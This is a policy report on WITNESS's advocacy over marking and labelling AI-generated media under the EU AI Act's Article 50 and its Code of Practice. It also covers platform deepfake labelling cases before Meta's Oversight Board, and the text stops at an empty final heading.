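# WITNESS's policy advocacy on labelling AI-generated content, in the EU AI Act and beyond

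## WITNESS, the ways of marking AI content, and Article 50

WITNESS is an international human rights organisation, founded in 1992, that helps people use video to document abuses. Since 2018 it has also worked on media made or altered by AI, and it advises governments and technology companies on how to mark, label and trace such media. Much of its recent advice concerns the European Union's 2024 AI Act. Article 50 of the Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or with certain kinds of AI-made content. Two later documents explain how to comply. Companies can choose whether to sign the first, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content ("the Code"). The second, the European Commission's Guidelines on Article 50 ("the Guidelines"), explains how the Commission interprets the law and is not binding.

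### Why a video organisation works on labels

Footage of abuse is useful only if people believe it. Convincing fakes make it easier for anyone caught on camera to claim that the footage is fake, and WITNESS's *Submission to Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus* (2025) lists this dismissal of real footage among the organisation's main worries about AI. The claim can work even where nobody has faked anything. On its blog, WITNESS describes a panic in Myanmar over a recording that was probably genuine but was suspected of being a deepfake, a recording made or altered with AI that passes for a real one.

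Labels could help with this or make it worse. If audiences come to expect proof of origin on everything authentic, a clip from a cheap phone without such proof starts to look suspect. WITNESS's *Navigating Human Rights in the EU AI Act* therefore asks that nobody devalue authentic material because it lacks a label or provenance (a record of where content came from and what was done to it). The record can also endanger whoever made the file, because it may hold a time, a place, a device number or a name, which a government looking for that person can read as easily as a fact-checker can. WITNESS's statement on the new EU rules, WITNESS (2026), says that "the right to remain unverified matters as much as the ability to verify." WITNESS wants disclosure to cover how someone used AI without identifying them.

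WITNESS has practical experience with both marking and detecting AI content. It says its involvement in the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) began in 2020. C2PA is an industry body, with Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC among its founders, that publishes an open standard for provenance records. WITNESS helped write the specifications and assess how people might misuse them, so when it has recommended C2PA to regulators, it has been recommending a standard it helped develop. Its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, launched in March 2023, passes suspicious clips from journalists and fact-checkers to specialists in media forensics. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reported that about 40 research and commercial experts examined dozens of clips in the pilot.

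### The methods and their limits

**Signed metadata** is information that travels in or with a file. Under the C2PA standard, a camera, editing program or AI generator writes a short record of what it did. It also computes a hash, a number that changes if the content changes, and signs the record and hash together with a private cryptographic key. Anyone's software can then check the signature against a public certificate and recompute the hash. If both checks succeed, the viewer knows whose key signed the record and that the content has not changed since. Each later tool can add its own signed record, building up a history of the file. But a valid signature does not make the record true, since a camera with a valid key can film a screen showing a fake. The record is also lost when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file to a platform that discards metadata. A file without a record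 may be synthetic or real, and it may lack one simply because it is old.

**A watermark** is embedded in the content itself. An image generator can shift pixel values in a pattern too faint to see. A language model can slightly favour words from a secretly chosen set at each step, so that a long passage contains more of them than chance would produce. A detector built for the pattern returns a score. Watermarks tend to survive screenshots and moderate compression better than metadata does, but they usually carry only enough information to identify the system or point to a fuller record stored elsewhere. Heavy editing or paraphrase can erase them, and a short text has hardly enough words to hold one. Forgery matters particularly to a group like WITNESS, because someone who can reproduce the pattern can add it to a genuine photograph and then use the detector's result to claim that the photograph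 is artificial.

**Fingerprinting and logging** don't change the file. In fingerprinting, the company behind a generator computes a compact summary of each output, designed so that similar images get similar values, and stores it in a database. An investigator computes the same summary for a suspect file and looks for a near match. Logging, which suits text, means keeping the output or a record of it for later comparison. A match is good evidence of origin even if someone has removed every mark from the file. Without a match, the investigator learns only that this company has no record of the file. Neither technique covers models that people run on their own computers, and a log of everything users have made is sensitive.

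**After-the-fact detection** needs no cooperation from whoever made the content. Software trained on real and synthetic examples looks for statistical traces of generation and gives a probability. In the Rapid Response Force's work, WITNESS found that some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases analysed, because of heavy compression or because the tools' training data did not represent the material. Clips reach the Force because journalists could not settle them, so the sample leans towards hard cases, though these are also the cases where an answer matters most. The 36% is therefore not a general error rate. Audio was the weakest area in the pilot, and the project's manager, Shirin Anlen, told GIJN that the field was less prepared for it than for video.

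**A visible or audible label**, such as an icon, a caption or a spoken notice, is the only one of these methods that works without software. Cropping easily removes it. It also gives the viewer very little information, since the same "made with AI" notice can appear on an invented massacre and on a real interview with cleaned-up sound. WITNESS therefore wants a fuller provenance record behind the label, and this demand shaped most of its comments on the Code.

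### What Article 50 requires

The Act divides responsibilities between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in a professional capacity. If a news agency makes a video with a commercial generator, the generator's maker is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output.

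The Act does not cover private use. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, a person who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and spreads it on social media is not a deployer, unless they regularly earn money from the activity. The person posting harmful material therefore often has no duty to label it, although the provider of the tool must still mark the output.

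The European Commission's *Article 50* page reproduces the law as amended in July 2026. Its paragraph 3 deals with emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and has little to do with media. The paragraphs that matter to WITNESS's campaign are these:

- **Article 50(1), on interaction.** Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious.
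- **Article 50(2), on marking.** Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. Their solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as this is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art.
- **Article 50(4), on disclosure.** Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated. They must do the same for AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.
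- **Article 50(5), on timing.** People must get this information clearly, in an accessible form, and no later than their first interaction or exposure.

Paragraph 2 does not name a technique, and a watermark, signed metadata or some combination could satisfy it. The choice of method, and of how much information a mark must carry, was left to the Code. The provider's mark does not fulfil the deployer's duty. The Commission states in its answers that a viewer must be able to perceive the disclosure of a deepfake without special tools, so a deployer cannot rely on a watermark alone.

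Most of the argument is about the exceptions. All these duties have an exception for certain uses that the law authorises to fight crime. The marking duty also does not apply where a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Under the Guidelines, the duty does not cover some outputs at all, including source code and very short sequences of characters.

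To count as a deepfake, content must closely resemble an existing person, object, place, entity or event and falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission widens this definition by reading "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. It also narrows the definition by letting deployers take their audience's expectations into account. Special effects in a feature film, for example, are unlikely to count because cinema audiences do not expect them to be real. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that does not spoil the display or enjoyment of the work.

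The exception for text is wider because it removes the duty altogether. It applies when a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A spelling check does not count as review. WITNESS has asked regulators to prevent this exception and the lighter rule for satire from becoming loopholes.

Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms, as Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) explains. A company with a turnover of €1 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €30 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks up to €300,000. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible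 where the same company supplies both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission calls this role limited, but it covers the best-known chatbots, whose makers train their own models.

### From consultation to application

WITNESS's *Policy submissions & advisory opinions*, a list that goes back to March 2023, has no entry on the AI Act from the years when the EU institutions were negotiating it. An opinion WITNESS sent to the Commission in May 2023 was about the Digital Services Act. The listed work on Article 50 starts in 2025, when the wording was already fixed and the open question was how to apply it.

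The Commission opened a consultation on the Guidelines and the Code in September 2025, and WITNESS replied by proposing the C2PA specifications as one possible way to meet the duties. The first draft of the Code came out on 17 December 2025, and WITNESS responded on 23 January 2026. The second came out on 5 March, and WITNESS responded on 30 March. WITNESS also took part in both of the Code's working groups, one on marking by providers and the other on labelling by deployers. The final text was published on 10 June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as a set of practical steps for meeting the law. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate, and signatories can rely on it to show compliance. Other companies must find adequate means of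 their own and may face more requests for information.

The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) shows that on 20 July 2026 the Commission approved only the content of the Guidelines, and that formal adoption would wait for the translations. Most accounts, including WITNESS's, say that the Commission adopted them that day. The Guidelines would not apply until formal adoption, so when Article 50 became applicable on 2 August, companies had an official interpretation that was public but not yet formally in use. By 5 November the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page offered the text in 23 languages.

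### The dispute over delay

While the Code was in preparation, the Commission was considering whether to relax the timetable. On 16 September 2025 it asked for evidence on a "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. WITNESS replied on 14 October and advised against any simplification that would delay the AI Act again. It joined European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, in opposing attempts to postpone or reopen the law.

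WITNESS argued that deceptive uses of AI were already spreading and that further delay would put off a coordinated response. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were late with the technical standards for the Act, and WITNESS warned against setting a precedent by treating their lateness as a sign that the law itself was unclear. It wanted the EU to give supervisors more money and support instead. It added that calling the exercise "simplification" risked reopening a debate about rights protections that legislators had already settled.

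In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Omnibus, which would have given generative systems already on the market six more months, until 2 February 2027, to meet the marking requirement. The legislators shortened this extension to four months, as the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) state. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a compliance website, had reported in May that the provisional deal cut it to three months, with a deadline of 2 December 2026, but the three-month figure was wrong. According to the same recital, providers needed the time to adapt their practices "without disrupting the market".

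That argument has some merit, because the final Code appeared only 53 days before Article 50 applied, which left little time to rebuild a large system's output around it. But providers had known of the duty itself for two years. The concession was also broader in practice than its wording suggests, because the systems already on the market before 2 August were the generators people were using that summer. Systems launched on or after that date had to mark their output from the start, and the deadlines for chatbots and deepfake labels did not change.

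WITNESS's wider fear about the Omnibus came partly true. Legislators delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or border control, from August 2026 to December 2027. One reason they gave was that standards were late, reasoning that WITNESS had warned against. They also softened the duty to train staff in AI. However, the law firm Lewis Silkin notes that a Commission plan to drop the registration of some systems failed. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Such images often circulate privately, where, as WITNESS has pointed out, a label does little for the victim.

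Some providers acted before the extra four months ended on 2 December 2026, the day the ban on intimate images took effect. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its model Claude, and that experts were rejecting claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse. Jarovsky's summary from 2 December covers the new duties and the maximum fines, and mentions no case against any company.

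## Machine-readable marking in the EU Code of Practice

Section 1 of the Code sets out how providers should mark AI output and how much a mark should tell people. The independent experts who led the drafting, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025), proposed many duties in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, several of them close to what WITNESS wanted. Three months later, in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) said they had made duties voluntary where they considered them to go beyond the AI Act. That decision led to most of WITNESS's defeats on marking.

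The final version is the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026). It uses "will" for measures that signatories must take, and "encouraged" and "may" for measures they can decline.

### Two layers of marking

WITNESS and the drafters agreed from the start that AI-generated content needed more than one mark. The first draft called for several layers, chiefly signed metadata and a watermark, because no single technique met all the law's requirements. WITNESS's *Comments regarding the EU AI Act's First Draft Code of Practice*, sent in January 2026, called this approach feasible and asked the drafters not to weaken it when allowing newer techniques.

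Under the final Code, signatories must put both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark on audio, images, video and text in a file such as a PDF. Text outside such a file cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Very short text needs no mark, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the threshold at 200 tokens (words or parts of words). One of the two marks is also enough for some physical products that keep their output inside the device.

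WITNESS welcomed the result, but the rule became easier to opt out of between March and June. The second draft would have let a provider switch to a single technique if independently verified benchmarks showed that it worked at least as well. The June version allows documented internal testing until recognised benchmarks exist, subject to review by the authorities.

They also dropped a requirement that images, audio and video carry a second, publicly readable watermark. It would have named the provider's detection tool and given an identifier for the file's metadata, which would have helped anyone with a screenshot. Signatories now have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, and a public marker of this kind is one of several ways they can do so.

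### What a mark tells the viewer

WITNESS's main complaint concerns the content of the mark. *Art. 50*, its reply to the Commission's 2025 consultation, gives an example from that year's protests in Turkey. People used AI to turn real footage of a man in a Pikachu costume at the protests into animated clips that showed the authorities chasing him.

The final Code requires only that the metadata record whether content is AI-generated or manipulated. A viewer who sees only that flag on one of the clips may wrongly conclude that nobody in a Pikachu costume joined the protests. Another may wrongly assume that someone just used AI to sharpen the picture, and still believe the chase happened.

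WITNESS would rather have a "recipe" that lists the AI and human ingredients. In March, in WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice*, it proposed dividing the record in two. System provenance data covers tools, models, operations and their order, and would be mandatory. Personal provenance data links the content to individuals, original source files or identifying circumstances, and would stay out unless whoever controls the data chose to include it. For an imagined Pikachu clip, the division might look like this:

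| Possible entry | Type of data | What a viewer would learn | Danger to the person who filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A video generator added new frames to an uploaded clip | System | AI produced the added scenes, and earlier material existed | Low |
| Name of the tool and version of the model | System | Which company's detector to try | Low |
| Order of steps: upload, animation, new soundtrack | System | Where AI entered the process | Low |
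| Time of generation | Hard to classify | Whether the clip is older or newer than the event | Moderate, if someone can match it to account records |
| Link to the original file, or its hash | Personal | Where to find the real footage, or how to recognise it | High, since police could match it to a file on a seized phone |
| Place and time of filming, device number, account name | Personal | Evidence that the original is genuine | High, since it can put a named person at the protest |

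The table also shows a limit of the proposal. Viewers could learn from system data that software had animated an uploaded clip, but not whether the upload was genuine footage. The best evidence for that is the original file, which WITNESS rightly treats as protected. The time of generation is hard to classify because it describes what the system did but can also help identify who used it.

The first draft would have required signatories to record the whole chain of AI and human steps where the technology allowed, which was much of what WITNESS wanted. WITNESS praised the draft for reflecting how people make media. The second draft made recording the chain optional. WITNESS thought the drafters had done this partly to protect privacy, and offered its division of the data as a way to do so while still recording the chain.

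The drafters did not adopt it. The final Code encourages signatories to record the name of the AI system, the company, the time and the type of edit, such as the removal of an object. They may also add the model and its version. Even a signatory that followed every recommendation could leave out the order of the steps, because the Code advises combining several operations in one marker for simplicity.

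WITNESS argued that Article 50 exists to deliver this kind of transparency about systems. The wording gives that argument limited support, because Article 50(2) requires providers only to make output detectable as artificially generated or manipulated, and an editing history goes well beyond that. In its questions and answers on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the European Commission insists that the Code adds no obligations to the Act. On that view, the drafters could recommend a provenance record but had little room to require one.

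### Personal data in the metadata

The first draft's measure on metadata did not mention privacy. In January WITNESS asked for three safeguards: no personally identifiable information by default, minimal user data where some was strictly necessary, and control over that data for the relevant data controllers and rights-holders. The second draft added a privacy clause on watermarks but none on metadata, which is much more likely to contain a name or location.

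In its March redlines, WITNESS gave two reasons for trying again. People disagree about what counts as personal data in a signed record, so companies relying only on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would handle such data inconsistently. WITNESS also expected other countries to use the Code as a model, including some with no law similar to the GDPR.

The final text moved towards WITNESS's position. It encourages signatories to add richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". It makes exceptions, much like the two WITNESS had proposed, for information that is strictly necessary or that a user asks to include. When an exception applies, signatories must follow EU data protection law, and the Code recommends that they store the information separately from the AI mark. But the Code only encourages signatories to leave out sensitive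 information, and the binding requirement repeats a law that already applied. A country that copied the clause without a law like the GDPR would gain very little, as WITNESS had feared.

The Code is firmer on fingerprints and logs. Signatories don't have to keep them, but those that do must limit them to the system's output, respect the protection of journalists' sources, and give users control over what is stored and for how long.

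WITNESS had less success with a right to remove personal data from existing records. In January it had welcomed the proposed ban on removing marks and did not ask for an exception. By March it had noticed that an AI editing service that deleted someone's name to protect them would technically break the rule. It proposed allowing deletion if the person concerned asked for it, or if the record did not need the information, as long as all the other provenance data stayed in place.

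The final Code tells signatories to keep existing metadata markings as far as technically feasible. It allows changes for "good faith, legitimate processing" and mentions security audits and research. A company could argue that protecting a person's identity also qualifies, and the GDPR may in some cases oblige it to erase the data anyway. WITNESS had wanted an explicit exception for protecting identity so that nobody would have to make that argument.

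Signatories must also prohibit users from intentionally stripping metadata from AI-generated content, as IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, points out. Someone who cannot tell which metadata fields are dangerous might delete them all as a simple precaution before posting a file. An activist who did this to a clip in which AI had disguised witnesses' faces might break the AI tool's terms. For free and open-source tools, the Code asks signatories only to advise users against removing metadata.

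### The dispute over open-weight models

A company that builds a product on an open-weight model and sells it in the EU must mark the output, like any other provider, but someone who downloads the model and runs it privately has no such duty. The Code's first draft therefore required signatories that released open-weight models to build a watermark into the weights during training, so that the output would carry it whoever ran the model.

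The second draft left this out, and WITNESS asked the drafters to put it back. It proposed that the original developer add the mark in training, that anyone who fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new examples) preserve the mark where feasible, and that hosting platforms check that the models they distributed had one. The final Code only encourages model developers in general to add watermarking at the model level. It has no separate measure for open weights.

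Opponents raised a legal objection and a technical one. The legal objection was that Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems, and a set of weights is not yet a system. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* notes that the first draft asked for these marks despite certain exemptions in the Act for open-weight models. WITNESS's answer shifted. In January it accepted that models as such were out of scope, and suggested treating marks added in training as an "enabling condition" for compliance further down the chain. In March it said that the measure was within scope and left the legal argument to others. The Act's recital 133 mentions marking at the level of the model, but as something that can make compliance easier for companies building on the model, not as a duty, so the drafters had reasonable grounds for caution.

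The technical objection is that the marks may not last, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the watermark, and merging a model with an unmarked one can dilute it. In 2025 the first draft's glossary called the security of such marks in downloadable models "inherently limited", because the key needed for the watermark comes with the model, at least implicitly. WITNESS conceded in 2026 that current techniques do not fully withstand aggressive fine-tuning or merging, but argued that "Imperfect friction is still friction" and that the weakness was a reason to invest in better techniques.

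WITNESS gave no survival rates for the mark, so it is hard to say how much friction the measure would add. Its argument is strongest for casual users, who would run a model unmodified and so produce marked images by default. It is weaker for the "motivated disinformation actors" whom WITNESS mentioned in support of the measure, because they have a strong motive to train the mark away and could also choose an older model or one from a developer that never signed the Code.

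The redlines also leave out the risk of forgery. If the key comes with the model, a capable attacker may be able to extract it and add the mark to genuine footage of abuse. That would add to the doubts about real evidence that WITNESS wants to prevent, so WITNESS ought to give the risk heavy weight. A binding rule would be easier to defend if detectors had to treat a mark from an open model as weaker evidence than one from a closed service.

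### Free detectors, TRIED and C2PA

A watermark is useful to the public only if people can check for it. In the 2025 consultation, WITNESS asked for fair access to tools such as SynthID, Google's watermarking system. The first draft required signatories to offer a free detector, and WITNESS defended the requirement against objections about cybersecurity and users misreading the results.

The final Code gives WITNESS most of what it wanted on detection. Detection must be free, although a signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if its costs are substantial. Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free access with no volume limit. The service must delete uploaded content immediately after the check, and detection must still work if someone has blurred faces in the file. Signatories can restrict detectors for watermarks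 in loose text to verified experts, because those results are less reliable.

Each company's detector may recognise only that company's marks, so a fact-checker with a file of unknown origin might have to try several. The February 2027 deadline for making detectors work together is meant to reduce this problem, and one option is a shared detector run by several signatories. WITNESS had recommended decentralised checking tools that people could use within the services where they already work.

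Marking does not help identify AI-generated files that were never marked. For these, WITNESS recommended TRIED, its own benchmark for comparing detection tools by accuracy, explainability and fairness. The consultation form asked for scores out of 5, and WITNESS gave TRIED 5 for transparency and accessibility, 4 each for effectiveness, robustness and reliability, and 3 for interoperability. Because WITNESS was rating its own work, which it described on the same form as early research, the scores are better read as a recommendation than as test results.

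The first draft would have required model developers to provide forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI without relying on a mark. WITNESS supported the idea but wanted the duty to apply to system providers. The final Code makes forensic detection optional because the drafters judged the technology too immature to meet the legal requirements.

WITNESS scored C2PA on the same form, giving it 5 for effectiveness and 4 on each of the other measures. WITNESS helped write the C2PA specifications, so it has a stake in this result too. Its explanation of the scores contains no test data and deals mostly with access, privacy and interface design. The 4 for robustness looks generous for a standard whose signed records disappear when someone takes a screenshot, but WITNESS counted watermarks and fingerprints as part of the C2PA approach, and these can help recover a lost record.

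WITNESS also criticised C2PA. The standard is open, but products must go through a conformance programme to join the recognised ecosystem, which WITNESS called "gated". It worried that smaller organisations would lack the money or administrative capacity to take part. This matters more now that the Code requires signatories to use established standards for signed metadata, because WITNESS regards C2PA as the leading initiative in that area. In January WITNESS had backed a partial remedy, in which providers would build a labelling function into their tools so that small publishers would not need to set one up themselves. The final Code makes that function optional.

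### Public reporting

The first draft required signatories to document how they complied and to show the documents to the authorities on request. In January WITNESS called these measures appropriate and asked for nothing more, but in March it asked signatories to publish summaries of their compliance measures and test results. If full publication was not feasible, it said, anyone should be able to request the documents without showing a particular interest, subject to protection for trade secrets.

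WITNESS argued that signatories owed the public an account of what they had done because they benefit from signing the Code, and that keeping records inside a company does not make anyone accountable. Wilson Sonsini describes the benefit as a presumption of compliance, although the Code itself says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The final Code did not adopt the proposal. Signatories must give their documentation to market surveillance authorities that make a reasoned request, and confidentiality rules then apply. Some details may warrant secrecy, since a full account of how a watermark fails could help people remove it, but a company could still publish its overall error rates.

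Free detectors partly fill the gap. WITNESS or a university could generate a few hundred images with a signatory's tool, compress and crop them, and count how many the detector still recognised. But outsiders could not learn from this what the company's own tests had found, or whether it had fixed a weakness it already knew about.

### The signatories

About 190 companies and organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The total is a poor guide to how many accepted the marking rules, because organisations sign only the sections that apply to them, and a publisher may have signed only the part on visible labels. Companies that make marking or detection tools can also sign, according to the European Commission's (2026) instructions.

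Signatories are also supposed to work together in task forces, which the Commission said on 10 September had yet to be set up. The delay matters for the marking rules because the AI Office is to consult the task force on providers' measures before it endorses benchmarks for watermarks and detectors. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories can keep testing their marks by their internal standards.

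## Visible deepfake labels in the EU and on platforms during elections

Section 2 of the Code covers deployers' visible and audible labels. WITNESS supported a common EU icon but disagreed with the drafters about what the icon should indicate.

### The EU icon

The first draft of the Code proposed shared categories of AI content and an icon with gradations to distinguish AI-generated from AI-assisted content. In January 2026 WITNESS doubted that people would understand the gradations. It preferred one simple icon, like the "i" for information, that people could click to see how the content was made. The second draft dropped the shared categories but still called for labels that sorted content by type. In March WITNESS described two workable designs and urged the drafters to commit to one.

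One option was a neutral icon, identical on all AI content. Clicking it would show the provenance information that the provider had put in the file. WITNESS thought deployers could adopt this icon immediately and consistently, because nobody would have to agree on categories first. But viewers would have to interpret the information themselves, and WITNESS conceded that a clear signal up front would probably have more effect than expecting people to look through provenance details.

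The alternative was a categorical label. Deployers would label content "AI-generated" or "AI-manipulated", or decide that it needed no label. Viewers would understand the label at a glance, but deployers would need shared rules on how to tell generated content from manipulated content, and on which edits are too small to need a label. WITNESS warned that such rules would be complex to write and maintain.

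The second draft asked for categorical labels without giving rules for choosing between them, which WITNESS called "the worst of both worlds". If someone used AI to add an invented ending to a real clip, one channel might label it "AI-manipulated" because the beginning is real, while another might label it "AI-generated" because the ending is not. The labels would be less consistent than a neutral icon, and viewers couldn't rely on them to know how AI was used.

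The label in the final Code shows the letters "AI" and is visible without a click. An interactive layer with further information is optional. Deployers can use the Commission's icon or an equivalent, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. For audio-only content, Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) mentions audio disclaimers. WITNESS had wanted a mandatory interactive layer and a symbol instead of letters. It had also wanted the EU to require the common icon, or at least give deployers stronger reasons to use it.

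The drafters' choice fits the law better than a neutral icon would. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that AI made or altered the content, and an "i" that doesn't mention AI until someone clicks on it would hardly do that. A deployer that shows only "AI" also avoids choosing between two categories, which removes much of the inconsistency WITNESS feared. But viewers learn very little from that label. An interactive layer would help only if it gave them more information, and it might not, since Section 1 lets providers leave out the editing history.

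### Satire and art

The AI Act allows less prominent disclosure for evidently artistic or satirical works. WITNESS accepted unobtrusive labels for such works but opposed a full exemption. People disagree about what counts as satire, so an exemption would be hard to enforce. WITNESS thought a generic icon would help, since it could be used on both satire and hoaxes.

The second draft gave examples of unobtrusive disclosure. A live satirical video could show a label in a corner for at least five seconds, and a gallery could put a notice at the entrance or mention the deepfakes when it sold tickets. WITNESS was happy with these approaches as long as audiences would notice the disclosure, but it wanted a minimum standard and wanted creators to treat disclosure as part of the work.

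In its 2025 reply to the Commission, WITNESS gave several examples of altered videos that signal the change to viewers. The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* used tools similar to those behind deepfakes to disguise interviewees who were in danger. Faint halos around their faces were a hint that the images were altered, and nobody could crop out a halo without losing the face. In Kendrick Lamar's video for "The Heart Part 5", the rapper's face turns into those of other celebrities, and he swipes a hand across it to signal the change. Both solutions are elegant, but viewers have to understand the hint, so regulators could reasonably ask for something plainer.

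A clear label does not always stop viewers from believing a deepfake. In September 2019 the Italian satirical programme *Striscia la Notizia* posted a crude face-swap of the former prime minister Matteo Renzi insulting a fellow politician. Some viewers believed the clip was real, even though it carried the programme's watermark and a clear written disclaimer. WITNESS still rated the disclosure as appropriate, but concluded that once a clip spreads through politicised private groups, its creators lose control over how others present it.

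A mandatory label can protect satire or burden it, depending on the joke. *Striscia la Notizia* was already using a label, which also gave it an answer to accusations of deception. A label does more harm to a joke that depends on a few seconds of doubt, because it must appear by the time people first see the clip. WITNESS proposed keeping the visible cue light and putting most of the information in the machine-readable marks. That seems a fair compromise for professional satirists, and the Act doesn't require people who post jokes privately to label them. The case for going further is weak, since nobody knows how many more people the Renzi clip would have fooled without its disclaimer.

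### Broadcasters' objections

Broadcasters thought the EU was already asking for too many labels. On 17 June 2026, a week after the Code came out, eight associations representing radio, television and advertising sales wrote to the Commission about its draft Guidelines. They objected that the draft widened the definition of a deepfake from content resembling "existing" people and things to content that was merely realistic, and that it judged deception by the most easily misled viewer instead of the average one. As a result, they argued, broadcasters who already worked under strict standards and editorial control would have to label clearly fictional material.

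The associations also objected to labels that stayed on screen or kept reappearing. They argued that Article 50(5) sets the latest moment for disclosure and creates no continuing duty. They warned of "banner blindness", in which people see so many labels on harmless content that they stop noticing the ones that matter. Visual clutter might also make reliable programmes look untrustworthy.

Their reading of the timing rule is plausible for a short clip that people watch from the start. It works less well for live television, where someone who tunes in halfway first sees the deepfake after the opening notice has gone. In applying the definition of a deepfake, the final Guidelines allow for what audiences expect, which should exclude much obvious fiction.

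The letter contained no measurements of banner blindness. WITNESS worried about a similar problem, which it called "icon fatigue", and wanted to solve it by putting more information behind the icon. That would help people who were curious about a label, but not those who had stopped noticing labels.

### Meta's labels and the Oversight Board

In 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, labelled some photographs "Made with AI" when people had only lightly edited them. The label was misleading, so Meta changed it to "AI Info", which implies less about how much of the work AI did. WITNESS cited the episode to the EU drafters as a reason to prefer a neutral symbol.

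Meta also has a "High Risk" label for AI content that could seriously deceive the public. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts, has faulted the company for not using it. The Board can overturn a decision on an individual post, but Meta can reject its policy recommendations. In November 2025, the Board ruled on a manipulated protest video that had circulated in the Philippines. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*, the Board let the video stay up but said it should have had the "High Risk" label. About 100,000 users had seen the video. Meta had queued it for fact-checkers, who never reviewed it because there were so many other posts.

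In December 2025, WITNESS sent Meta's Oversight Board a comment on an AI video that purported to show missile damage in Haifa during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. The video had reached 700,000 views without a label. WITNESS described how internet blackouts during the war had left a gap that misleading AI content could quickly fill, and the Board cited this analysis in its decision, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). The Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the post up without a High Risk label. It also asked Meta for separate rules on AI content, better detection and provenance details at scale.

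WITNESS welcomed the decision but doubted that Meta would act on it, saying the company had not meaningfully implemented the Board's 2024 recommendations on sexual deepfakes. Meta has since promised to improve how it shows provenance details to users. It acknowledged that it still had work to do to help people distinguish fully AI-generated content from content partly edited with AI.

### An AI video before the Hungarian election

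A Hungarian case raised the question of when a political deepfake needs a label. In November 2025 a Facebook page posted an eight-second video that appeared to show Péter Magyar, then the main opposition leader, raging about automated campaign calls. The Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026) reports that the video had over 100,000 views and that 209 users complained about it. Meta sent only one of those complaints for review, and an automated system left the video up.

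Meta told the Board that the video would not have merited a label even if its policy staff had seen it at the time, because it seemed to be a joke and the election was still five months away. More than 1,400 of the roughly 3,000 reactions were laughing, which gives the first reason some support. The second is weaker, because a post can stay online until polling day. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2026) proposed a lower threshold, under which content would be labelled whenever there is a reasonable risk of it misleading a significant part of the public.

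WITNESS also questioned how much labels could achieve in an election. *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) describes a video posted by Fidesz, then the governing party, of a young girl mourning a father supposedly sent to fight in Ukraine. In the caption, Fidesz admitted that this "may be an AI video" but added that war was truly horrific. The example shows that a campaign can make a disclosure part of its message. WITNESS argued that the video could still stir up fear of an opposition victory, but it had no measurements of how the video affected voters, and Fidesz lost the election.

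Other Hungarian examples show how hard it would be to write rules around satire or individual deepfakes. One TikTok account called its videos "satirical parody" but also spread claims about forced conscription. Another combined AI-generated news presenters with real footage taken out of context. A label could identify the presenters as AI-generated, but viewers would not learn from it that the footage was misleading.

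WITNESS also warned that people wrongly call authentic media AI-generated. This had happened in about a third of the cases that its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force received, though those cases were disputed clips, not a sample of all political videos. During Ghana's 2024 election, for example, a vice-presidential candidate claimed that a genuine recording of his own speech was doctored. Such false claims help explain why WITNESS wants platforms to preserve provenance records and watch for coordinated networks of accounts as well as label fakes.

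The Board never ruled on the Magyar video. WITNESS submitted its comment on 7 May 2026, and five days later the Board announced that it had closed the case because the user had deleted the post. It said it would consider the comments in relevant future cases.

### Missing labels

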